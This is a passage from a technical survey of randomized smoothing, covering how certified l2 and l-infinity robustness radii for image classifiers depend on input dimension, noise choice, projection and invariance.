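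A single classifier is enough to prove such a limit, because a smoothing certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed p_A. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, and f returns A unless the mean of its input's d coordinates is more than t above the mean of x.

1. Averaging d independent noise values gives a standard deviation of σ/√d, so the mean of a noisy copy is very close to the mean of x.
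2. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. For symmetric noise, at most σ²/(2dt²) of the copies have a mean more than t too high. If a share 1 − p_A of the copies lies above the threshold, t can be at most σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).
3. An attacker who raises every coordinate by t moves the centre of the cloud onto the threshold. Half of the copies now lose label A.
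4. This change has an l-infinity norm of t and an lp norm of t·d^(1/p), so no certified lp radius can exceed σ/(√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the l-infinity limit is 0.032 for CIFAR-10 (8.1 steps out of 255) and 0.0046 for ImageNet (1.2 steps). Gaussian noise does not reach these limits, because they come from Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst noise of a given variance. The mean of Gaussian noise across coordinates is exactly normal, and the averaging classifier changes its label at R/√d, where R is the Gaussian l2 radius. This is 2.7 steps for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. R/√d is therefore the largest l-infinity radius that p_A alone can certify with Gaussian noise.

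The choice of noise distribution can also make the certified l2 radius shrink with dimension. Suppose each noise value is drawn uniformly from an interval centered on zero, so the noise fills a cube. For a standard deviation of σ, the cube has sides of 2√3σ, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no certified l2 radius can exceed 2√3σ/√d. Shifting every coordinate by 1/d of the side leaves the old and new cubes overlapping in (1 − 1/d)^d of their volume, or about 37%. A classifier that returns A throughout the old cube and another label outside it has p_A = 1 at the original input, but it gives the other label to about 63% of the noisy copies of the shifted input. The shift has an l2 norm of only 2√3σ/√d, which at σ = 0.25 is 0.016 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0022 for ImageNet. Gaussian noise avoids this because its density fades gradually, with no sharp edge.

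### How much noise an l-infinity certificate needs

One might hope to do better with noise that is correlated between pixels. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, ruled this out by proving a limit for every possible noise distribution. They require the label to survive all changes of up to η per coordinate whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than s in probability, whatever the base classifier. The noise variance, averaged over the coordinates, must then be at least

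η² d (1 − s) / (800 s²).

The required standard deviation of the noise grows as √d. For η = 8/255 and s = 0.5, it is at least 0.087 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for ImageNet, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need 2.6 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet, and the latter would overwhelm the image. The theorem's constant is thus loose by a factor of about 30, but the growth with d is the same, and Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an l2 radius and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do. A second theorem shows that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the coordinates.

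Their proof looks at how far the noise cloud overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. If the two barely overlapped, a classifier could return A on one and something else on the other, so a guarantee for all classifiers requires heavy overlap. A shift of length L leaves heavy overlap only if the noise spreads well beyond L in that direction. The longest shifts that an l-infinity limit allows go to the corners of a cube and have length η√d. Many of these corners lie at right angles to one another, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do in the plane. The noise must therefore be wide in at least d/2 perpendicular directions at once, and Pythagoras's theorem adds up the squares. For p = 2 the same argument asks only for a constant variance per coordinate. (The paper's discussion gives √d as the growth of the squared noise length in that case, but the theorem gives d.)

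Both limits apply to certificates that must hold for any base classifier with the observed probabilities. They do not rule out a classifier that is robust to l-infinity attacks. The classifier that reads a single pixel is robust for most images, and this could be proved from its weights.

### The 5/√d bound for l2

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended these negative results to the l2 norm. Their bound covers any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, a much larger family than the one Kumar and colleagues treated. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it and use it to motivate a method that smooths two smaller images. Leaving out a correction of one part in two million, the bound is

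R < (5/√d) × T,

where T is the radius of the ball around x that contains a share p_A of the noisy copies.

For noise that looks the same in every direction, the bound follows from the concentration of measure on spheres. A point at distance T from the centre typically has a coordinate of about T/√d along any chosen direction, and only about one in two million points lies more than 5T/√d along it. A base classifier could therefore return A inside the ball except in the small cap beyond that distance, and still have almost exactly the observed p_A. Moving x by 5T/√d towards the cap puts the centre of the noisy copies on the cap's flat face, so at least half of them land beyond the face and lose label A.

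Xia and colleagues read the bound as showing that the certified l2 radius falls in proportion to 1/√d. Wu and colleagues make the same claim in a poster: "The radius scales as O(1/√d)." But T also depends on d. The calculation for Gaussian noise follows.

1. The noise has a length of about σ√d, which varies by about 0.7σ from copy to copy.
2. To contain 99.9% of the copies, the ball must reach 3.09 standard deviations beyond the average length, so T is about σ(√d + 2.2).
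3. Multiplying by 5/√d gives 5σ(1 + 2.2/√d).

The two factors of √d cancel, so the bound tends to 5σ as d grows. It is 5.20σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.03σ for ImageNet. The abstract of *Completing the Picture* is more careful than the poster, describing upper bounds with "a constant multiplier of order Θ(1/d^{1/2})". That order is correct for the factor in front, but it is not a claim about the product.

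The poster's plot and the corresponding figure by Xia and colleagues both use σ = 1/√d, which keeps the length of the noise vector at about 1. The table compares this choice with a fixed σ, using p_A = 0.999 in every row.

| Noise level σ | Input | Ball radius T | Upper bound on R | Actual Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | ImageNet | 97.5 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
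| 1/√d = 0.0180 | CIFAR-10 | 1.04 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| 1/√d = 0.0026 | ImageNet | 1.01 | 0.013 | 0.0080 |

At a fixed σ, neither the bound nor the certificate declines much as d grows, although the volume of a ball with that radius shrinks rapidly. The sevenfold fall in the lower half of the table comes from making σ seven times smaller. So for Gaussian noise, the theorem alone gives no reason to expect R to shrink. Choosing σ = 1/√d would still be right if base classifiers could tolerate noise only up to a fixed total length.

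### A class region shaped like a ball

Some classifiers do behave this way. Suppose that f returns A inside a ball of radius ρ around x and another label everywhere else. The distance from x to the nearest change of label is ρ in any dimension, but a noisy copy lies about σ√d from x. Nearly every copy stays inside the ball when σ√d is somewhat below ρ, and nearly every copy leaves when it is somewhat above. The designer must therefore keep σ below about ρ/√d. Since 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, the certified radius is at most about 3.81ρ/√d.

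The table works this out for ρ = 1, with σ set so that about one noisy copy in a million leaves the ball.

| Quantity | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| σ at which p_A falls to one half | 0.0180 | 0.0026 |
| σ used | 0.0170 | 0.0026 |
| Certified radius at the centre, 100,000 samples | 0.065 | 0.0097 |
| True radius of the smoothed classifier at the centre | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Distance to the boundary of the base classifier | 1 | 1 |

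The absolute radius here falls by almost the full factor of seven for two reasons, although the base classifier's margin stays at 1. First, smoothing shrinks the region, because a noisy copy of a point at distance r from the centre lands about √(r² + σ²d) from the centre. Second, the certificate covers only a small part of the region that remains.

The second loss is largely due to sampling. If we knew p_A exactly, we could keep shrinking σ, and R would approach ρ in every dimension. But at CIFAR-10's dimension, certifying even half of ρ would need a σ of about 0.011, making R 45 times σ. That requires p_A to be extremely close to 1, and establishing this would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ samples.

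Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, analysed ball-shaped regions in this way. They proved that the smoothed region vanishes by the time σ reaches ρ√(c/d), where c is the number of classes and a point counts as in the region if its probability is at least 1/c. With two classes and ρ = 1, this bound on σ is 0.82 at d = 3 and 0.20 at d = 50. The values they found numerically were lower, 0.651 and 0.141, and the second matches 1/√d. They also plotted the certified radius at the centre against σ. It rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak was lower in higher dimensions. With exact probabilities, R would only fall as σ grows from zero. A peak appears when something such as sampling or rounding caps p_A below 1.

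Assuming that a class region fits inside a ball of fixed radius is restrictive for images, because the space of images grows with the dimension d. The smallest ball around the cube of valid images has radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues note that a class region inside this ball vanishes at a noise level that does not depend on d. Their formula gives a noise level of 0.707, and the direct calculation for large d gives 0.5.

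Trained networks do better than that. At σ = 1.00, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues still classified 44% of test images correctly, even though the noise vector was twice as long as the radius of that ball. The regions it assigned to those images' classes must extend far outside the space of valid images, into inputs that are mostly noise, as one would expect from training on noisy copies.

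### Cones and nearly flat boundaries

Some regions fall between a ball and a half-space, where smoothing loses nothing. They are unbounded but still curve away from the boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues model them as a round cone, whose width is given by the half-angle between its axis and its side. A half-angle of 90 degrees gives a half-space. They prove that with two classes, smoothing moves the tip of any narrower cone inward by an amount proportional to σ. With more classes, the proof covers only cones below a certain half-angle, but this limit is still wide, at 83.2 degrees for CIFAR-10 and 75.2 degrees for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

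The size of the retreat depends on the length of the noise. If x lies on the axis at a distance h from the tip, the cone's half-width there is h·tan θ. Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the axis and has length about σ√d, so most noisy copies of x stay inside the cone only if h·tan θ is greater than σ√d. The margin of x, its distance to the side of the cone, is h·sin θ, so an image on the axis keeps its label after smoothing only if its margin is more than about σ√d·cos θ.

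| Half-angle θ | Margin needed, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Margin needed, ImageNet, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 9.8 | 69 |
| 80° | 2.4 | 17 |
| 89° | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| 90° (half-space) | 0 | 0 |

Even a cone one degree from flat reduces an ImageNet image's margin by 1.7, because it bends away in all 150,527 perpendicular directions at once. A boundary that curves in only a few directions reduces the margin far less. Mohapatra and colleagues computed certified radii for points on the axis of a cone at d = 25. At best, the radius was 84% of the distance to the cone's side for a half-angle of 80 degrees, and 49% for 10 degrees.

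Classes differ in how compact their regions are, so noise should hurt some classes more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1.00, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, the best class. The mean certified radius of correctly classified images rose steadily with σ, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. But when misclassified images are given a radius of zero, the mean peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and then fell to 0.32. These results fit the geometric explanation but don't prove it, since cats may be harder for any classifier to recognise under noise.

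### Larger images can tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution can instead increase the certified radius R. More noise can be added to each pixel of a larger image before its content becomes unrecognisable, so the designer can choose a larger σ, which increases R.

The argument is exact when the extra pixels are copies. Suppose we replace each pixel with a k by k block of identical pixels, so that d becomes k²d, and the new base classifier averages each block before running the old one. Averaging k² independent noise values divides their standard deviation by k, so noise of level kσ on the large image becomes noise of level σ on the small image. The old classifier then receives the same distribution of noisy inputs as before, so p_A is unchanged and the certified radius is kσΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is k times the old one.

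With k = 7, CIFAR-10 images have the same dimension as ImageNet images. The table starts from σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, for an image whose root-mean-square colour value is 0.5.

| Quantity | 32 by 32 pixels | Enlarged to 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Certified radius R | 0.58 | 4.07 |
| l-infinity guarantee, R/√d | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
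| R as a share of the image's length | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| R as a share of the noise length | 4.2% | 0.6% |

Certified robustness has grown sevenfold, stayed the same or fallen sevenfold, depending on the measure, even though the classifier has learned nothing new. The growth in R is also a smaller gain than it seems, because the l2 norm of any visible change grows sevenfold too.

Real photographs differ from this construction because their neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical, and higher resolution adds new detail. That detail may help a classifier, or the noise may destroy it. If the class depends on fine texture, averaging pixels to reduce the noise also removes the texture that the classifier needs.

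Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks that had not been trained on noisy images and measured the accuracy for each class.

| Noise level σ | Median class accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Median class accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 78% |
| 0.12 | 15% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet network kept two thirds of its median accuracy at a noise level that left the CIFAR-10 network with almost none, even though the ImageNet noise vector was seven times as long. This agrees with the argument of Cohen and colleagues and is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on total noise length. However, the networks and classes also differed, so resolution may explain only part of the gap. At σ = 0.50, median class accuracy fell to zero on both datasets, which also shows how much the noise tolerance of smoothed classifiers depends on training.

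### Noise that depends on the input

Using a single σ for all images is a compromise. Images near a decision boundary keep their labels only if the noise is small, while images far from it could tolerate much more, which would raise the limit that sampling places on their certified radius. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) examined methods that choose σ separately for each input. They found that several earlier such methods lacked valid certificates, and that in high dimensions σ can hardly vary between inputs.

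An attacker who moves x to x + δ also changes the noise level, from σ₀ to σ₁. In high dimensions, the noisy copies of each point lie in a thin shell around it, with radius σ₀√d for x and σ₁√d for x + δ, and even a small difference in σ separates the shells. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5, the copies lie at a distance of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. If f returns A for the outermost 99.9% of these copies and another label closer in, then changing σ to 0.47 puts the copies at about 26.1, well inside the region with the other label. The smoothed classifier would change its answer even if x had not moved. The worst base classifier therefore has a spherical boundary, instead of the flat one it has when σ is constant.

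Súkeník and colleagues compute how small σ₁/σ₀ can be before no certificate is possible. The ImageNet row is for 256 by 256 pixels.

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The permitted difference in σ shrinks as 1/√d. With p_A = 0.999 and a constant σ of 0.5, the ordinary formula certifies a CIFAR-10 image to a radius of 1.5. To certify even a radius of 1 with varying noise, the designer must first show that no input within that distance uses a σ more than 4.7% lower than the one used at x. In practice the limit is stricter, because the thresholds in the table allow for no movement of x.

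Typical distances between images also grow as √d, which gives σ more room to change from one image to the next. Súkeník and colleagues argue that the ratio of noise levels between two random test images must still approach 1 at a rate of 1/√d, because they expect σ itself to grow as √d, as it does with duplicated pixels, and a larger σ tightens the limit on how fast it may change. They also give a valid certificate for a slowly varying σ. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this method eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they think the design needs further improvement.

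### Sampling from two noise distributions

The Gaussian certificate is pessimistic because it assumes the worst base classifier that fits one number, p_A. Double sampling, introduced in 2022, measures how often f returns A under two different noise distributions and assumes the worst classifier that fits both measurements. The second measurement rules out some of the bad cases, so the radius can only improve. In their review, Kumari and colleagues call it the only approach that had so far offered proofs and a possible solution to the curse of dimensionality.

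The claim that the certified l2 radius can grow as √d at a fixed σ rests on a strong assumption, that the base classifier returns A at essentially every point of a ball around x that contains a fixed share of the noise. This ball has a radius of about σ√d. If the second noise distribution covers only this ball, and every sample from it gets label A, the worst-case classifier can return other labels only outside the ball. The attacker must then push half of the noisy copies out of the ball.

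Suppose the ball has radius T. A shift of length r raises the typical squared distance of a noisy copy from x from σ²d to σ²d + r², so at least half of the copies stay inside the ball as long as r² is below about T² − σ²d. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and a ball that holds 99% of it, this gives a radius of 3.4 for CIFAR-10 and 8.9 for ImageNet, compared with 0.58 from p_A alone. The radius grows only as d^(1/4), because Gaussian noise lies in a shell so thin that T barely exceeds σ√d. Growth of √d requires a non-Gaussian noise distribution whose length varies by a constant proportion of itself, so that T² − σ²d grows in proportion to d.

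Changing the noise without the second measurement may do little to increase the certified radius. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived the radius for one family of alternatives to Gaussian noise and found that it converges to the ordinary formula as d increases. Concentration of measure suggests this result. If noise has no preferred direction and its length stays close to σ√d, its component along δ is nearly normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the exact distribution of lengths.

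The assumption about the ball excludes the case that limits the ordinary certificate, a flat boundary that cuts through the ball. For example, a classifier with a flat boundary at a distance of 0.58 has p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25. Its true radius is 0.58, so no method can certify more. Which case better describes a real network is an empirical question. The attacks of Cohen and colleagues often succeeded within twice the certified radius, which suggests that the flat boundary is often the better model.

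With 100,000 Gaussian samples, the certified radius is still limited to about 3.8σ, because a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance could also return A on every noisy copy. Adding a second set of samples changes this limit only slightly if its noise is about as wide in each direction as the first set's. For the certified radius to grow with √d, we must therefore either know the probabilities exactly or use a number of samples that rises exponentially with d.

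## Proofs about projection: what a lower-dimensional input guarantees

If a class region is narrow mainly in directions unrelated to the label, removing those directions before classifying may let the classifier tolerate more noise. The proofs show that this gives a certified region with a far larger volume, but the certified l2 radius still comes from the usual formula.

### A cylinder instead of a ball

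The method of Pfrommer and colleagues, projected randomized smoothing, classifies an image x in four steps.

1. Project x to p numbers, z = Uᵀx, where the d × p matrix U has orthonormal columns.
2. Make many noisy copies of z by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the p numbers.
3. Multiply each noisy copy by U to turn it back into an image, and run an ordinary network on that image.
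4. Return the commonest label.

Steps 2 to 4 are randomized smoothing on inputs with p coordinates, so they give a certified radius R around z. To carry this guarantee back to the original image, suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ. The projection is linear, so z changes by Uᵀδ, and the label stays the same as long as

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

Only the part of δ in the p kept directions counts towards this length, so the certified region is a cylinder. It is a ball of radius R in the kept directions and extends without limit in the other d − p directions.

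Suppose a projection in the plane keeps the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) and discards v = (0.6, −0.8). A radius of R = 0.5 then certifies a strip of width 1 that runs along v. Adding 100v = (60, −80) to the input keeps it inside the strip, but adding the much smaller 0.6u = (0.48, 0.36) moves it outside.

The largest ball around x that fits inside the cylinder has radius R. Pfrommer and colleagues prove in an appendix that every change shorter than R stays inside the cylinder, because projection never lengthens a change. A change slightly longer than R along a kept direction leaves the cylinder. An attacker with a fixed l2 budget can use all of it on kept directions, so the guarantee against l2 attacks is no better than R.

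| Direction of the change | Longest certified change | Example: R = 0.58, d = 3,072, p = 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | R | 0.58 |
| Random | About R√(d/p) | 1.5 |
| Discarded | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The middle row holds because a random change has only about p/d of its squared length in the directions the projection keeps. The row describes accidental noise better than it describes an attack.

### Noise before or after the projection

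*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding noise to the full image and then projecting gives the same classifier as projecting first and then adding noise. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in all d coordinates, the covariance matrix of Uᵀε is σ²UᵀU, which equals σ²I because the columns of U are orthonormal. So Uᵀε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the p coordinates. In the plane, the noise (ε₁, ε₂) shifts the recorded value by 0.8ε₁ + 0.6ε₂, which has variance 0.64σ² + 0.36σ² = σ². The network therefore receives the same distribution of images in either order and returns each label with the same probability.

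Projected smoothing is therefore ordinary smoothing of a base classifier whose first layer is linear and fixed. The formula for R and the ceiling set by sampling are unchanged.

With the projection, we also know that the base classifier's output doesn't depend on the input's component in the null space. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, prove a general theorem about invariances like this one. If a classifier never changes its label under some group of transformations, and we have certified some set of inputs around x, then any input that one of the transformations can move into that set is also certified.

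They apply the theorem to point clouds, sets of points in space such as those a laser scanner produces. If the classifier ignores translation, moving all the points by the same amount cannot change the label. The certificate holds as long as the movement left after subtracting the average is shorter than R. This region is also a cylinder, and its null space consists of the common shifts. The theorem also covers rotations, but their region has a different shape.

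Knowing about the null space does not increase the radius in the kept directions. For a change along a kept direction, the worst base classifier in the proof by Cohen and colleagues has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. This classifier ignores the null space, so we cannot rule it out, and it limits the radius to R.

### What projection can and cannot improve

Any classifier that takes Uᵀx as its input is also a classifier of x, because multiplying by Uᵀ can be its first step. Projection therefore cannot raise the best achievable certified accuracy, and can lower it if the label depends on something the projection discards. Impossibility theorems that cover every classifier, such as the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, also apply to projected classifiers.

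Training rarely finds the best classifier, though, so projection can help. Suppose the training data vary only along u, and a linear classifier's score is the position along u plus twice the position along v. The weight of 2 is left over from random initialization. Gradient descent never changes it, because each update is a combination of training images, and none of these has a component along v.

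An image at position 0.58 along u then lies 0.58/√5, or 0.26, from the decision boundary. Projecting onto u removes the leftover weight and increases the distance to 0.58. The Gaussian certificate R of a linear classifier equals this distance, so the projection also raises R from 0.26 to 0.58. At σ = 0.25, it raises p_A from 0.85 to 0.99.

In this example, projection more than doubles the l2 radius, but better training could have done the same by setting the leftover weight to zero. Training on noisy copies already partly reduces this weight, because the noise has a component along v, which makes the weight cause errors. So projection probably helps a network trained for smoothing less than it helps an undefended one.

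### How much volume the cylinder adds

Pfrommer and colleagues measure the benefit of projection by volume. An l2 ball of radius R in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2) R^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. For fixed R, this volume approaches zero as d increases, because Γ(d/2 + 1) eventually grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power d.

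The cylinder has infinite volume, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid images. They shift the colour values to run from −½ to ½, which puts mid-grey at zero. If R is at most ½ − t, their theorem says that this part has a volume of at least

[π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − p).

The first two factors multiply to give the volume of a ball in the p kept directions, and the last is a lower bound on the extent along the discarded ones. The factorial now depends on p instead of d.

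The proof builds a simpler region that fits inside both the cylinder and the cube:

1. Shrink the cube so that its sides have length 1 − 2R, and take the slice of it that consists of images with the same projection as x.
2. To each image in this slice, add every change of length up to R in the kept directions. Such a change moves no coordinate by more than R, so the result stays inside the full cube.
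3. The slice and the ball of changes are perpendicular, so their volumes multiply.
4. A theorem that Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979 says that any flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1, whatever its dimension or angle. If the slice misses the centre of the cube, fit a smaller cube around the point of the slice that is nearest to the centre in the l-infinity norm. This shortens the sides by 2t.

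The number t is the smallest l-infinity norm of any image with the same projection as x. It is the largest deviation from mid-grey that remains when the discarded part of x is chosen to make that deviation as small as possible. A mid-grey image has t = 0. If the projection keeps the direction of uniform brightness, changes in the null space cannot alter the average colour value, so t is at least the distance of that average from mid-grey. With such a projection, an all-white image has t = ½, and the theorem guarantees no volume for it.

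Pfrommer and colleagues use t = 0.4 as a typical value for natural images. Computing t means solving a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed too much memory for ImageNet. Checking whether a given change δ lies in the cylinder is still easy, since it only requires the length of Uᵀδ.

A larger R enlarges the ball but shrinks the slice, so the bound can fall as R rises. A certificate for R also holds for every smaller radius, and so we may put the most favourable one into the formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives

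r = min(R, p(1 − 2t) / (2d)).

For d = 3,072, p = 450 and t = 0, the second term is 0.073. A ball of radius 1 in 450 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻³²¹. The factor 0.073⁴⁵⁰ is about 10⁻⁵¹¹, and the slice contributes 0.854²⁶²², or about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The bound is the product of these three numbers, about 10⁻¹⁰¹². With t = 0.4, the best radius and the sides of the slice are both five times smaller, which multiplies the bound by 0.2³⁰⁷² and reduces it to about 10⁻³¹⁶⁰.

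The table gives each volume as a power of ten, and the projected rows are for R of at least 0.073. The ImageNet column keeps p at 450 for comparison, although a real ImageNet classifier might need more directions.

| Region | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Side of a cube of equal volume, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 ball with R = 0.58 | −4,192 | −332,500 | 0.043 |
| Cylinder bound, t = 0.4 | −3,160 | −107,000 | 0.094 |
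| Cylinder bound, t = 0 | −1,012 | −1,788 | 0.47 |

At t = 0.4, the cylinder bound for CIFAR-10 exceeds the ball's volume by more than a thousand orders of magnitude. In 3,072 dimensions, however, a cube with the bound's volume has sides only 2.2 times as long as a cube with the ball's volume. The ImageNet column also shows that the bound still falls exponentially with d when t is above zero, even if p stays fixed.

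The bound is a poor measure of how robust a classifier is. At t = 0.4, the best radius is 0.015, so an image with a certified radius of 0.1 and one with a certified radius of 1.0 get the same bound. The bound can also be far below the true volume. For an image with t = 0 and R = 0.58, a normal approximation puts the true volume near 10⁻³⁷⁰.

The theorem also does not require the projection to suit the data. At the same t, projecting onto 450 random directions gives the same bound as PCA. Ignoring directions can increase a classifier's certified volume whether or not those directions matter to the label. For example, if a classifier reads only the first pixel, a certified radius of 0.25 can cover half the cube.

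### More noise in fewer directions

Projection can increase the l2 radius if it lets the designer use a larger σ. Awasthi and colleagues compare the length of the noise with the length of the image. Projection cuts the length of the noise from about σ√d to about σ√p, while an image close to the kept subspace retains nearly all of its length. The designer can therefore multiply σ by about √(d/p) and keep the same ratio of noise length to image length as without the projection. For d = 3,072 and p = 450, this factor is 2.6.

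For a base classifier with a ball-shaped class region of radius ρ, projecting the input from d to p dimensions raises the largest usable σ from about ρ/√d to about ρ/√p, a gain of a factor of √(d/p). The full gain is also available in the example with duplicated pixels. Averaging each 7 by 7 block is, apart from a constant factor, a projection from 150,528 dimensions to 3,072, so σ could grow by a factor of 7.

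The argument assumes that the classifier fails because of the total length of the noise. If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to a kept direction, noise in the discarded directions never affected the label, so removing it doesn't help. In their experiments, Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 directions in each colour channel, for which the full factor is 2.26. They got their best results with half that factor, only 1.13 times the noise they used without projection.

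### l-infinity attacks and the choice of basis

Projection also changes the conversion from an l2 certificate to an l-infinity one, because only the part of a change that lies in the kept directions can affect the label. Let N, the infinity-to-2 norm of the projection, be the greatest length of Uᵀδ when no coordinate of δ exceeds 1 in magnitude. If an attacker changes each coordinate by at most η, the projected change has length at most ηN, so the label cannot change if ηN is below R. Awasthi and colleagues therefore divide R by N instead of √d to get the l-infinity radius.

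The norm N always lies between √p and √d. If each coordinate of δ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the average squared length of Uᵀδ is the sum of the squared entries of U, which is p because each of the p columns has length 1. At least one pattern of signs must reach this average, so N is at least √p. For p = 450, the l-infinity guarantee can therefore improve by at most a factor of √(d/p), or 2.6, at the same R.

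The upper end comes from the change δ = (1, 1, …, 1), which brightens every coordinate equally and has length √d. If the projection keeps this direction, the change keeps its full length and N equals √d. Photographs vary widely in overall brightness, so PCA on pixel values will usually keep a direction close to this one. If the projection keeps 95% of the length of δ, N is at least 0.95√d, and the guarantee improves by at most about 5%. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only u = (0.8, 0.6) gives N = 1.4, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 without projection.

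Awasthi and colleagues get a larger improvement by measuring the l-infinity norm in another basis. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, and they limit the change in each wave's strength. Uniform brightness in one colour channel is a single coordinate in this basis, so keeping it raises N only slightly. If the projection kept exactly p of the waves, N would equal √p.

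Their projection for CIFAR-10 keeps 600 directions across the three channels, so √p is 24.5. Computing N exactly is NP-hard, so they solve an easier problem that gives the upper bound a certificate needs. Dividing by this bound, 30.22, instead of √d improves the l-infinity guarantee by a factor of 1.8.

This guarantee differs from one on pixel values. With R = 0.58, it allows each wave to change by up to 0.019. Brightening a whole colour channel by c changes one wave by 32c, so the DCT guarantee covers a uniform shift of only 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a step on the 0–255 scale, while the underlying l2 certificate covers a shift of 0.018. Awasthi and colleagues argue that a perturbation must be small in the DCT basis to escape notice. They show CIFAR-10 images in which a large change to a single wave is visible even though no pixel changes by more than 0.09. This is a good reason to add a limit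 in the DCT basis, but not to drop the limit on pixels.

### When the true label changes inside the certified region

A constant label is desirable only while the correct label also stays the same. Because the certified cylinder extends without limit along the null space, an attacker might be able to change what the image shows without leaving it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, raised this concern about neural networks in general. They call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the classifier's output has not. To produce such inputs, they built an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. Of these numbers, 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet photograph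 with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient-based search had a similar effect on ResNet-152, a standard network.

The same construction works with a projection. If we add the discarded part of a frog photograph to the kept part of a ship photograph, the classifier will give the sum exactly the same output as the original ship photograph. The result should be less dramatic here, because PCA discards the directions in which photographs vary least, so the sum would probably look like a ship with slightly altered texture.

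But an attacker can replace the discarded part of a real photograph. For d = 3,072 and p = 450, the null space has 2,622 dimensions, and the attacker can use as much contrast there as the range of pixel values allows. That may be enough to draw a recognisable shape in a fine checkerboard pattern.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true label is known exactly. The data lie on the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier ignores 10 coordinates, measures the length of the vector formed by the other 490, and is nearly 100% accurate on test points.

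A typical point on the inner sphere has a squared length of 0.98 in the coordinates that the classifier uses and 0.02 in the others. Moving it by 0.70 along the unused coordinates puts it on the outer sphere, which changes its true class but not the classifier's label. A cylinder certificate for the original point would cover this move and correctly guarantee that the label stays the same, but that label would be wrong for the new point.

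Bounded certificates can fail in the same way if the bound is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy for l-infinity changes of up to 0.4. Within this limit, they altered digits to resemble other digits and asked people to label the results. On 100 images altered by an algorithm, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

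The same researchers tested a defence that is related to projection and keeps only the largest DCT coefficients of each image. They changed a small number of pixels in each image and selected the images in which people then saw a different digit. The defended network agreed with people on 38% of these images, and an undefended network agreed with them on 80%.

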